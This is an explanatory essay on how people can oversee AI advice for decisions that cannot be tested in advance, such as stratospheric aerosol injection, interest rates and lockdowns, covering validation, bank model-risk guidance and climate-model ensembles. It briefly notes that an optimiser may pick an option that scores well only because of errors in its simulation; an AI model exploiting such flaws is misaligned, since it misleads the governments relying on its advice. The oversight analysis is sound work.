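# Overseeing AI recommendations that cannot be tested before acting

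## When can a recommendation not be tested before acting?

People usually judge advice by trying it. A drug company gives a new compound to some volunteers before selling it to millions, and a software firm shows a new page to one user in a hundred. Some decisions can't be tested this way. A government that closes schools in a new epidemic, or a central bank that raises interest rates, acts on a whole country at once and learns the results only afterwards, if at all. Researchers are now building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise on such decisions, and somebody has to decide whether to follow the advice.

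A recommendation is difficult to test without ground truth, the correct answer to compare it with. Sometimes a correct answer exists but cannot be obtained. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses that case. A cardiologist may be sure that an illness is not heart disease without being able to name it. If each multiple-choice question goes to a randomly chosen specialist who can only confirm or reject one option, the rejections alone are enough to estimate an AI system's accuracy. With four options, accuracy equals three times the share of rejected options that the system avoided, minus two. A system that avoids them 90% of the time is therefore right about 70% of the time. The method requires every question to have exactly one correct option, so it cannot be used for a question such as "How should the world cool the planet?",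 even with more specialists.

### One decision: where to release the particles

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) means releasing reflective particles, or gases that form them, high in the atmosphere to cool the Earth. Nobody has done it at scale. Suppose a group of governments has agreed to use SAI to cool the Earth by a certain amount, and asks an AI system which latitudes to inject at. In simulations, injecting at the equator overcools the tropics and reduces rainfall the most per degree of cooling, while injecting at 60° north and south overcools the Arctic.

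The governments might have to wait about 8 to 14 years after deployment to see the difference between strategies. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) uses existing simulations of five strategies that start in 2035 and all aim at 1.0°C above pre-industrial temperature. Petchetti and Visioni trained a statistical classifier to identify the strategy from a single year's temperature, rainfall and sea ice. It became reliable only in the mid-to-late 2040s, and at its best identified the right strategy 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Global average temperature, the number most people would watch, could not distinguish the strategies because each one adjusts its injections to hit the same value.

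On yearly averages, a poor choice of latitude could look like a good one for about a decade. The exact dates are unreliable because they come from one climate model with three runs per strategy, and changing one classifier setting moves them by up to six years. Using the same climate model, Labe and colleagues needed only about five years of data to tell whether SAI was happening at all. It takes longer to learn whether the chosen strategy was the best way to cool than whether it cooled, and one aspect of the first question can never be answered.

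### Five obstacles

If the governments wait until 2050, they will know the climate under the strategy they chose, but not what it would have been under the other four. Nobody ever observes the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under an option not taken.

The effect of a treatment on a unit *u*, such as a patient, a country or a planet, is the difference Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), where Y_t(u) is the unit's outcome under treatment *t* and Y_c(u) is its outcome under the alternative *c*. Since one unit cannot receive both at once, one of the two outcomes is always missing. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), the classic statement of this problem, calls it the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". The definition also makes every effect relative to the alternative. Raising interest rates, for example, has one effect compared with holding them and another compared with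 cutting them.

Taken alone, this proves too much. It applies to flicking a light switch, and nobody doubts what light switches do. Holland describes the ways people get round it:

- They apply one option and then the other to the same unit. This works if the unit responds the same way at both times ("temporal stability") and if the first trial leaves no lasting mark ("causal transience").
- They use two units so alike that either can stand in for the other ("unit homogeneity").
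- They assign many units at random to the two options and compare the averages. This estimates the average effect, which may say little about one particular unit if effects vary a great deal.

Most of medicine and engineering relies on these routes, although all of them rest on assumptions that data cannot fully confirm. A decision counts as untestable here when none of the routes is available, or when the answer arrives too late to use. Delay causes the second problem, and the remaining three obstacles contribute to the first.

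One is the lack of a close precedent. A past case can substitute for a trial if it resembles the present one. For SAI the nearest thing is a large volcanic eruption, such as Mount Pinatubo in 1991, which cooled the planet by about half a degree and then faded within a few years. That is a pulse, and SAI would be a programme of decades. (Researchers also dispute how much a small deliberate release could teach.)

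Irreversibility breaks causal transience. If the first option leaves the unit changed, then trying the second option afterwards tests it on a different unit.

Finally, advice can change the system it describes. Investors, households and firms act on what they expect a central bank to do, so a rule that fitted their past behaviour may stop fitting once the bank adopts it. Economists call this concern the Lucas critique. Similarly, an alarming epidemic forecast can prompt people to take precautions that make it wrong. In both cases, the advice itself causes temporal stability to fail.

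The table shows how the five obstacles apply to three types of decision. The entries are rough judgements, and individual decisions of each type could fare better or worse.

| Obstacle | SAI | Interest-rate policy | Pandemic restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome arrives too late | Severe: about a decade to tell strategies apart in simulation | Moderate: markets move at once, inflation much later | Mixed: infections show within weeks, lost schooling over years |
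| Nobody sees the result of the rejected option | Severe: one atmosphere | Severe: one economy, and other countries differ | Moderate: regions allow comparison, but infections cross borders |
| No close precedent | Severe: eruptions are brief | Usually mild, severe in an unusual crisis | Severe for a new disease, milder as data accumulate |
| The act or its effects are permanent | Injection can stop, but the masked warming then returns quickly | The rate can come back down; bankruptcies remain | Rules can lift; deaths and missed schooling remain |
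| The advice changes the system | Mild for the atmosphere, though governments may relax emissions cuts | Severe | Severe |

Recommendations about stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) and interest rates are hard to test for nearly opposite reasons. SAI has no past cases to study, although the atmosphere does not react to policy announcements. Monetary policy has a long record of past cases, but the people whose behavior produced that record were watching the central bank and responding to what it said.

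### Cases that strain the categories

A central bank committee can reverse a rate rise at its next meeting, but some of the effects will remain. Firms that failed in the meantime stay closed, and families that sold their houses don't get them back. Policy announcements can also have lasting effects. *Interpreting the Interpreter (2025)*, a study that simulates traders' reactions to European Central Bank press conferences, starts from the observation that policy language "triggers immediate and irreversible market reactions" on publication. For testing, it matters whether a policy's effects fade, and how easily the policy can be repealed is a poor guide to that. The same distinction matters when deciding whether to wait for more information before acting.

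Researchers can test vaccines well, even though a vaccination cannot be undone, the disease may be new, and a rare side effect may take years to appear. They can do so because many people can take part. Half the volunteers get the vaccine, half get a placebo, and the average difference between the groups estimates an effect that cannot be observed in any single volunteer. A change to the whole atmosphere cannot be tested this way, because there is no second atmosphere to leave untreated. Vaccine trials have a similar limit. They measure protection for those who take part, but not how vaccinating an entire country would affect the spread of the disease, because the country is also a single large unit.

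Even when the hardest decisions in a domain cannot be tested before acting, others may be easier to test. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Greece used an AI system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test at 40 border entry points. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes how Eva sorted travellers into types and divided the scarce tests between types with known high infection rates and types about which it had little data. Each laboratory result then gave feedback on one small decision. Testing some less familiar types also produced evidence that Eva would have missed by focusing only on types with known high rates. A national lockdown is a single large decision that doesn't allow this kind of repeated, small-scale learning.

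### Three kinds of AI adviser

"AI advice" covers systems that work in quite different ways, and an overseer has different things to check in each.

An emulator is a machine-learned model trained to imitate a slower simulation or past observations, and it can answer "what if" questions quickly. The usual check is a hindcast, which economists call a backtest, in which the model is run over past events whose outcomes are known. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight AI models of the atmosphere. The models were trained on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2014 and tested on the decade from 2015 to 2024, though data from the first year and a half of that decade had been used to develop one of them. Most had smaller average errors over the training years than a conventional physics-based model, but that model had not been tuned to the reconstruction.

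The researchers then raised the temperature of the whole sea surface by 2 and by 4 degrees. These conditions are out of distribution, meaning that they are unlike anything in the models' training data. Physics-based models and theory predict that land will warm more than sea. Results from two of the AI models roughly matched this expectation, but three predicted that the land would cool. Henn and colleagues call this cooling implausible, and it surely is, but they also note that there is "no definitive ground truth" for the warmed-ocean runs, so the judgment rests on physics rather than on an observed outcome.

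The hindcast gave some warning. The three models that cooled the land had also lagged behind the actual warming of 2015 to 2024. But another, ArchesWeather, followed that decade's warming better and then missed the extra warming over land. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response (2026)* found a similar gap for an ocean emulator. The paper compared the emulator with a conventional simulation under the conditions of 6,000 years ago. The emulator reproduced the large-scale patterns but did worse in the ocean's interior, and better scores on common measures during training did not guarantee better skill on the ancient climate. Because the test compared the emulator with a simulation, a pass would show that it imitates the simulation well, but not that the simulation resembles the real ancient ocean.

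An optimiser goes beyond "what if" by searching a simulation for the policy that scores best on a stated goal. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem (2019)* proposed combining the two kinds of system, so that one learns by trial and error how to control SAI using a fast emulator of a climate model. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) took a similar approach in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*. They warmed the oceans of a simulated Earth by 4 degrees and let an optimiser choose how much to cool five bands of sea. The simulation can calculate how a small change in each band would alter the result, so the optimiser adjusts all five, runs the simulation for eight days, and adjusts again. The steps are short because weather is chaotic, which makes the calculation unreliable beyond about two weeks. Over two years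 the method removed about 92% of the warming over land.

Dubey and colleagues present this as an idealised demonstration. It imposes the sea-surface cooling directly and leaves out the particles and the ocean's own adjustment. An optimiser also adds a risk that a plain emulator lacks. Because it searches for high scores, it may select an option that scores well because of errors in its simulation.

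The third kind is a language model that reads evidence and argues for an option. *FedSight AI (2025)*, by Hou, Rao and colleagues, used several language-model agents to simulate the committee that sets the main US interest rate. The agents read economic indicators and the Beige Book, the central bank's survey of regional business conditions, then debated the options and voted. Such a system gives its reasons in ordinary language, so an overseer can at least check them for false statements. It is much harder to judge from a transcript whether the recommended rate would serve the economy better than the alternatives.

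### Why a recommendation is harder to mark than a forecast

The simulated committees have predicted past decisions well. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) backtested its committee on 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. The average error was 8.3 basis points (0.083 percentage points), and the committee correctly classified 91% of decisions as rises, cuts or holds. Hou and colleagues report 93.75% accuracy on the meetings of 2023 and 2024.

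These scores measure how well the systems predicted the committee's decisions, which anyone could check once the committee had acted. They don't measure whether the rates were right. If the committee had kept rates too low for too long, a system that matched it at every meeting would still have received a perfect score.

To mark a recommendation one needs a good deal more. A recommendation starts from a set of scenario projections, statements of what would follow if stated conditions held, with one for each option. It then weighs the possible results by how good or bad they are. In the simplest version, an adviser picks the option *a* with the highest value of

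Σ P(o | a) × V(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* under option *a*, V(o) is the value placed on that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If the options are to raise, hold or cut, history supplies an outcome for one of them. The other two projections stay unmarked. And no outcome at all supplies V, so an adviser could get every projection right and still give advice that the public would reject.

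The value judgements are often explicit in the code. Among the epidemic optimisers that Liu and colleagues survey, one learned a lockdown policy by minimising a weighted sum, with a weight of 1.0 for each day of lockdown in a region, 1.0 for each infected person and 2.5 for each death. No data from an epidemic could show that 2.5 was the correct weight. Another study valued a lost year of healthy life at $10,000, $50,000 or $100,000 and used an optimiser to calculate how much social distancing was worthwhile. Liu and colleagues also warn that combining lives and livelihoods into a single score can hide other reasonable balances between them, especially if the weights are badly chosen.

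Even a goal that sounds neutral can do this. Dubey and colleagues gave their optimiser two versions of the same aim: restoring the average temperature over land, and restoring the pattern of temperature from place to place. Both versions removed a similar share of the warming. The first concentrated its cooling on the equator, which turned the warmed climate's excess tropical rain into a shortfall of about the same size. The second spread the cooling across the bands, used about 10% more of it, and left an error in equatorial rainfall almost ten times smaller. Neither goal included rainfall, and someone checking only the average land temperature would have approved both plans. The researchers therefore recommend checking any such plan on quantities that the optimiser was not asked to improve.

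## What can model validation show when the outcome has never been observed?

Checking a cooling plan on rainfall as well as temperature will expose some bad plans, provided that the simulation gets rainfall right. Modellers make two checks to find out whether it does. Verification means checking that the code solves its equations correctly. Validation means checking that the equations fit the world well enough for the intended use, which is close to the common definition that Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) report.

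Verification needs no observations of the world. A programmer can take a case simple enough to solve exactly on paper, such as heat spreading along a metal bar, and check whether the code gives the same answer. This works as well for a simulation of SAI as for one of tomorrow's weather, because the right answer comes from mathematics. Much of the 2020 argument over CovidSim, an epidemic model that informed British lockdown policy, was about the quality of its code. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes the limit of such checks. People build simulations for cases that nobody can solve on paper, and a match on the simple cases does not show that the code is right for those.

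Code can also solve the wrong equations correctly. If a model of the stratosphere ignores the way particles clump together, debugging the code won't fix the omission. This is structural error, which comes from what the equations leave out or get wrong, and no choice of parameters removes it. To find it, modellers have to compare the model with the world, which is difficult when the outcome has never been observed.

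### Can anyone prove a model of nature true?

Rykiel (1996) noticed that some writers on ecological models called validation essential while others called it impossible. Oreskes and colleagues made the best-known case for "impossible". One of their examples was the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where planners relied on models to show that the site would stay safe far into the future. They use "verify" in a stronger sense than programmers do, to mean showing that a model is true. (For the programmers' check they prefer the word "bench-marking".) Their argument goes like this:

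1. One can prove that a prediction follows only in a closed system, where nothing left out of the statement can affect the result. Suppose an author promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, and the author is out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete.
2. Models of natural systems are never closed. A groundwater model needs to know how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but geologists have measured this in only some places, and usually on a much smaller scale than the model's grid. The measurements themselves depend on assumptions about instruments and chemistry.
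3. Every test of a model is therefore a test of its main idea together with these extra assumptions, or "auxiliary hypotheses". When the prediction fails, the modeller may be unable to tell which of them was wrong.
4. When the prediction succeeds, a different model might have given the same result. Two errors may also have cancelled out, often without anyone being able to tell.
5. It is therefore a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent, to conclude from a match that the model is true. One might as well find the author at home and deduce that it must be raining.

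Successful predictions are still some evidence for a model. Oreskes and colleagues accept that they "confirm" it, in the sense of making its basic picture more likely to be sound, and that many varied successes do this better than a few similar ones.

The premises are hard to fault, but they prove less than an overseer needs. As the three authors say, the argument applies to every scientific hypothesis. It covers the equations behind a bridge as well as those behind a waste store, although people have good reason to trust the bridge more. The argument does count against calling a model "validated". *Ground-water models* (1993) also objects that the public takes a "validated" model to be a correct one, whatever caveats the modellers attach.

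Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, offers a way to tell the bridge from the waste store. Parker agrees that nobody can establish a model's truth and that past success guarantees nothing, but objects to the idea of confirming "the model" at all. Modellers usually know from the outset that some of their assumptions are false. They may even leave out a real process on purpose, to learn how much it contributes. And someone who thinks that good temperature results have confirmed a climate model may go on to trust its rainfall, which nobody has checked. Parker would ask whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, and defines this in two ways:

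- A model is adequate for a purpose in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate for a purpose in a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve it.

Parker's example of the second is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane pushes ashore. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might use it to predict whether the water at certain places will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. A judgment that the model is adequate would apply to those forecasters, using their usual method, in a climate like today's. Someone would have to judge the model again for other users or another climate.

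Climate scientists already work somewhat like this. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they excluded some models from a recent generation, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming, but kept them when estimating some other quantities. This makes sense if models are judged by their adequacy for a purpose, though it looks inconsistent on the older way of thinking.

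Parker's view helps less when the outcome is never observed. Suppose a model is used to find the best of five SAI strategies. Nobody could tell whether it had succeeded in that one case, because the outcomes of the strategies not chosen would never be observed. A model's reliability for a type of use can be measured only if there are many cases of that type, and there are none of "choosing where to inject particles into the stratosphere". One could widen the type to "predicting the climate effects of particles", which includes volcanic eruptions. That would provide a record, but on an easier task, and somebody would have to argue that success there carries over. In a handbook chapter with the same title, Parker lists scarce observations and opaque models among the obstacles to evaluation, and accepts that confident verdicts are sometimes hard to reach.

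Still, governments can choose a more modest purpose for a model, and whether it is valid depends on that purpose. A simulation might be good enough to rule out injecting only at the equator, if basic physics supports the result and the harm is large, but not good enough to choose between two strategies that differ by a few per cent in rainfall.

### Why a good match with the past can mislead

The usual evidence that a model can predict the future is a hindcast. A toy example shows how little a perfect one can prove. Suppose greenhouse gases have added 3 watts of heating to every square metre of the Earth, and particle pollution has taken away an unknown amount, F. The planet warms by *s* degrees for each watt that remains, so that

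warming = *s* × (3 − F).

Thermometers show 1°C of warming, and greenhouse gases add 3 watts of heating per square metre. One modeller sets *s*, the warming per watt, to 0.5 and F, the watts of heating offset by pollution, to 1. Another sets *s* to 0.8 and F to 1.75. Both models reproduce the observed 1°C exactly. If greenhouse heating rises to 4 watts and the pollution disappears, the first model predicts 2°C of warming and the second 3.2°C. Their estimates of how much the pollution had been cooling the planet also differ, at 0.5°C and 1.4°C.

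The numbers are invented and real models are far more detailed, but the difficulty is the one in the fourth premise above. There is one equation with two unknowns, so the average temperature can't show which modeller is right. The regional pattern of warming might. Pollution gathers over some regions while carbon dioxide spreads everywhere, so the two models should predict different patterns. This is a reason to value varied tests over a very close fit to one curve.

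The second difficulty is that modellers usually know the past when they build the model. Oreskes and colleagues describe a common remedy in hydrology, where modellers split the data in two, adjust the model to the first part and test it on the second. The model tends to fit the second part poorly, so the modeller adjusts it again, and the test data become part of the tuning. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy", and ask readers to consider how different that sounds from "verified" when the subject is a toxic waste site. Machine learning developers who choose among versions of a model by their scores on the test data have also tuned to the test. A hindcast is safest when the modeller settled every part of the model before seeing the data, but that is hard to arrange for events that everybody remembers.

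Oreskes and colleagues point out that a small error in the inputs may make no difference over a few decades of records but a large difference over a much longer period. The system may also change in ways that the record doesn't contain, and SAI is intended to cause such a change. A physics-based model includes some knowledge that still applies in the new conditions, such as the conservation of energy. An emulator trained only on past weather may have nothing comparable, which may help explain why ArchesWeather performed well in its hindcast but not with warmer oceans.

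A failed hindcast is stronger evidence than a successful one. If a model can't reproduce what happened, then something in the model, its inputs or the observations is wrong, even if nobody yet knows what. Hindcasts are therefore most useful for ruling out models. How much a successful hindcast supports a model depends on how easily a wrong model could also have succeeded.

### How banks check their models

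Banks have turned these ideas into a routine. They use models to price loans and estimate losses. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many relied on models that underestimated how much different investments could lose at the same time. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, blames part of the losses on a lack of independent challenge to those models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which stayed in force for 15 years.

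SR 11-7 had three components of validation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A review of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and data. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as conditions change. Outcomes analysis compares its outputs with what happened, often through a backtest. The guidance also included "effective challenge", which is critical review by informed people with the independence and standing to change the model. In the 2011 wording, this depended on "incentives, competence, and influence", and the regulators detailed separate reporting lines, reviewers' pay and explicit authority to challenge developers.

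On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance keeps the three components and effective challenge, but it is shorter and looser. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old threshold was $1 billion. They will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

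Another change matters more for untestable advice. Under the attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". Effective challenge still requires independence, but Orrick reads the passage as a notable step away from the old emphasis on it. This may do little harm when loans soon default or are repaid, since the results will show if a reviewer was too lenient. But rigour is hard to judge from outside if no result ever comes, and knowing that the reviewer had no stake in the answer is then a large part of the evidence for it.

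A footnote in SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learned models, so a bank would apply it to a statistical credit score but not to a chatbot that recommends whom to lend to. Even without the footnote, the chatbot might not count as a model, because the definition covers methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates", and a recommendation in prose is not obviously one of those. Banks are expected to use their own risk management practices to determine suitable controls for anything excluded.

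The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies would publish a separate request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

Other documents have partly filled the gap. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had published its own examination questions and risk tiers. On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the name it now uses for AI following an executive order. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, and examiners may rank a use by its possible consequences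 instead of its technical sophistication. Under that approach, a simple program with permission to move money could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

That principle is sensible for policy advice too. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the framework also counts reversibility among the factors that can raise or lower a use's risk. The framework offers less on validation, where it suggests that the older principles "may be instructive", with adjustments for systems that vary from run to run or that a vendor keeps updating. The framework is not binding on banks.

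Bank regulators wrote this validation routine for credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and similar work, where banks usually learn the outcome. Even there, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Applying the routine to a policy that nobody has tried goes beyond the uses it was written for.

### A language model's recommendation, step by step

Suppose the governments that want to use SAI put their question to an outside company's language model. It reads the published simulations and recommends injecting at 15° and 30° in both hemispheres. The steps in SR 26-2 make a useful checklist, although it covers neither governments nor language models.

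Under the guidance, model development begins with a clear statement of purpose, which is still possible when the outcome has never been observed. "Recommend the best strategy" is too vague, since the best strategy could be the one that disturbs rainfall least or the one that saves the most Arctic ice. Once the governments have chosen and weighted their aims, the model only has to predict what each option would do.

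Engineers and reviewers can verify parts of the advice. Engineers can confirm that the software runs the neural network correctly, but the network contains no written equations for the stratosphere that they could check the code against. Reviewers can still repeat any calculation the model shows, look up its references and check whether the simulations it cites gave the results it reports. They can also ask the same question many times, rewording it and reordering the options. This is an inexpensive way for the governments to find out whether the recommendation is unstable, as it would be if the answer moved from 15° to 60°. A stable answer would show that the model is consistent, but it could still be wrong.

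Conceptual soundness is much harder to assess. The reviewer of an economic model can read its assumptions and dispute them. A language model's assumptions, if it can be said to have any, are spread across billions of numbers learned from text that the company may not disclose. Where theory is hard to examine, SR 26-2 suggests using interpretability measures, which are attempts to find out what inside a model drives its output, and comparison with other models. Comparison is reassuring only if the models don't share the same mistakes. The model's own explanation is not a substitute, because it is also output and may not describe how the model reached its recommendation.

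The governments also know how they will use the model but can't see how the company trained it, and the company can't foresee every use. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that judging data by their fitness for a purpose can fail when one group generates the data and another uses them. Wallis was not writing about AI, but the problem looks similar here. Under SR 26-2, a bank that can't see how a vendor trained its model should still learn what it can about the model's design, data and performance.

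A better substitute is to review the argument itself, regardless of what produced it. The governments could require a predicted change in temperature, rainfall and ozone for each set of latitudes, with a reason and a source for every figure. Specialists could then check the figures against physics and against climate simulations that they run themselves. If the case for 15° and 30° holds up without relying on the language model, nobody has to trust the language model. The governments would instead rely on the climate simulations, which have the weaknesses already described but which people have studied for decades. This approach doesn't work if the argument is too long or too difficult for the specialists to follow.

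Outcomes analysis fails for the recommendation itself, because of the long delay and the missing counterfactuals. Three kinds of indirect evidence could stand in:

- The model can make predictions that come due soon, for example about how the cloud from the next large eruption will spread. Reviewers can score these honestly, but there may be few of them.
- Reviewers can test it on past eruptions. The model has probably read about those, however, so a good score may be memory.
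- Researchers can treat a new, unpublished climate simulation as if it were the real world. The language model recommends a strategy for that simulated planet, and the researchers then run all five strategies and see which did best. This is the only one of the tests in which the counterfactual is available. It measures how well the model reasons about a planet that obeys the simulation's equations, and any structural error in those equations goes undetected.

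On Parker's view, each of these tests needs a further argument linking success on the tested task to success on the real one. The third test is closest to the actual decision, and the first is closest to the actual planet. A model that did badly on either would be a poor source of advice, so both are worth running even though passing them would not show that the model will succeed on the real task.

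Ongoing monitoring works, but only after the decision has been acted on. SR 26-2 allows for a bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until then. With SAI, that interim period could last for decades. Since operators can adjust injections as they go, the governments could write down in advance what they expect to observe besides global average temperature after one, three and five years, and which results would make them change course. They should also record which version of the language model gave the advice, because the company may replace it with one that nobody has checked. When a decision takes effect all at once, monitoring can only inform the next one.

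Effective challenge is the part of validation that depends least on observed outcomes, because a critic can notice a missing option or a bad assumption without one. SR 26-2 calls for reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing to get things changed. For SAI, expertise and independence are hard to combine, since many of the people who understand the simulations best also built them. The language model may also have a better command of the research than any of its critics. If they then find no fault, the advice may be sound or they may be unable to find what is wrong with it. The governments could get some idea of which by planting known errors in a few practice recommendations and counting how many the critics catch. If the critics miss half of them, their approval of the real recommendation is weak evidence that it is sound.

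## Does agreement among models show that they are right?

When nobody can check a recommendation against its outcome, an obvious next step is to ask a second model. If twenty climate models all predict that injecting particles at the equator would reduce tropical rainfall, how much stronger that evidence is than one model's prediction depends on whether all twenty could be wrong for the same reason. Climate scientists and philosophers have argued about this for years, and much of what they worked out also applies to language models.

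### How scientists assemble a climate ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models, or of runs of one model, whose results people compare or combine. Running one model many times from slightly different starting weather conditions shows how much of a result is due to chance. Researchers need different models to reveal structural error, because every run of one model uses the same equations.

The best-known collection comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres around the world run the same experiments and publish the results. Centres that have a model choose whether to take part, so the collection was not designed to cover the range of plausible models. Some climate scientists therefore call CMIP an "ensemble of opportunity", as Kuma, Bender and Jönsson explain in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (2022).

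For the same reason, the spread of the results is not a probability distribution. If six models out of ten predict less rain for some region, the chance of drying is not necessarily 60%. If one centre submitted four more versions of a model that predicts drying, the share would rise to ten out of fourteen, or 71%, although nobody would have learned anything about rain. The share would be a probability only if someone had drawn the models at random from all the plausible ones, with more plausible models more likely to be drawn.

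Averaging the models also relies on assuming that they are independent and scattered evenly around the truth. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) describe this as the usual assumption and doubt it.

### Family trees

One reason for doubt is that many of the models are related. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature or rainfall was. Models came out close together if they were from the same institution, shared a version of the same atmosphere code, or were successive versions of one model. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that the newer models matched observations better, but most were still strongly tied to their predecessors.

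Kuma and colleagues used the published descriptions of 167 climate models to trace their code. The final version of their study, *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (2023), sorts the models into 12 main families. According to the 2022 draft, the three largest families supplied about 70% of the model versions in the sixth phase of CMIP, up from about half in the third. One of these families grew from American code that anyone can download, and another from code that European centres license widely, so they didn't necessarily grow because they were the best.

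Related models don't always give the same answer. In CMIP6, every climate model descended from the British HadAM code simulated more warming than average in response to carbon dioxide, and every descendant of a model from the University of California, Los Angeles simulated less. Results from the two largest families were spread widely around the average. A shared ancestor is therefore a reason to suspect shared errors, but it doesn't show how large they are.

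### What shared error costs

A short calculation shows how much shared error matters. Suppose *n* models each estimate some quantity, such as the warming of a region. Each estimate has an error that is zero on average and has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The variance of the average estimate is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

Inside the brackets, nσ² comes from the models' own variances, and the rest comes from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing each model with another. If the errors were independent, averaging *m* models would give a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent models the ensemble is worth:

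m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With r = 0.3, 20 models count as 20/6.7, or about 3, independent models, and 100 count as about 3.26. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/r, so no number of models with this correlation can count as more than about 3.3. Reducing the correlation helps far more than adding models. With r = 0.1, 20 models would count as about 7.

Based on how similar their errors were, Pennell and Reichler estimated that 24 climate models from the third phase of CMIP were equivalent to about 8 independent models. In the formula, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.09.

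Even this can be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the errors average out to zero. If every model omits the same process and so runs half a degree too cool, their average will also be half a degree too cool, however many models are included. Researchers who measure only how the models scatter around their own average won't detect this shared error.

### One model, one vote?

The simplest way to combine models is to give them equal weight, which climate scientists call "model democracy". This ignores how the models are related, but the alternatives also have problems. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of models predicted temperature significantly better than the full set. A good match with the past isn't enough to determine which models deserve more weight, as the earlier example with pollution and warming showed.

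The sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6) made it harder to defend giving every climate model equal weight. The models' average climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, rose from about 3.3°C in the fifth phase to about 3.8°C in the sixth. Zelinka and colleagues, in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (2020), found values from 1.8 to 5.6°C among 27 of the new models. Ten were above 4.5°C, and these became known as the "hot models".

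In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, judged that climate sensitivity is likely between 2.5 and 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. It based this range on observed warming, ancient climates and studies of processes such as cloud formation, rather than on a vote among models. It then projected future global temperature by combining the model projections with observed warming and its sensitivity estimate. Kuma and colleagues point out that other parts of the report still use plain averages of the models.

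Counting by family would have solved part of the problem. When Kuma and colleagues gave each original ancestor equal weight and divided that weight among its descendants, the rise in average sensitivity between the two phases shrank from 0.47°C to 0.06°C. Much of the apparent rise may therefore have come from which families contributed more models. Weighting institutes equally didn't work as well, because institutes share code. It widened the gap between the phases in the processes that amplify or dampen warming, such as clouds and melting ice, while counting by ancestry nearly halved it.

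That result has limits. Counting by ancestry widened the gap in a different quantity, the heating that a doubling of carbon dioxide causes directly. The researchers also had to decide how to divide the models into families, and they treated the two largest as separate even though they share an ancestor. And even when two generations of models agree, both can be wrong.

Every weighting scheme can also throw away something useful:

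- Weighting by performance can exclude a model that is unusual but plausible, which makes the range look too narrow.
- Weighting by independence can penalise a model that other centres copied because it was good.
- Weighting by diversity can give too much influence to outliers.

Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015), in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*, looked for a compromise between counting every model equally and ignoring the duplicates. The IPCC's approach seems better where it is available, because it relies on evidence from outside the ensemble. There is plenty of such evidence for global climate sensitivity. There is very little for the effect of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) on rainfall in one region, so it is safer to treat the models' results there as a list of possibilities than as a distribution.

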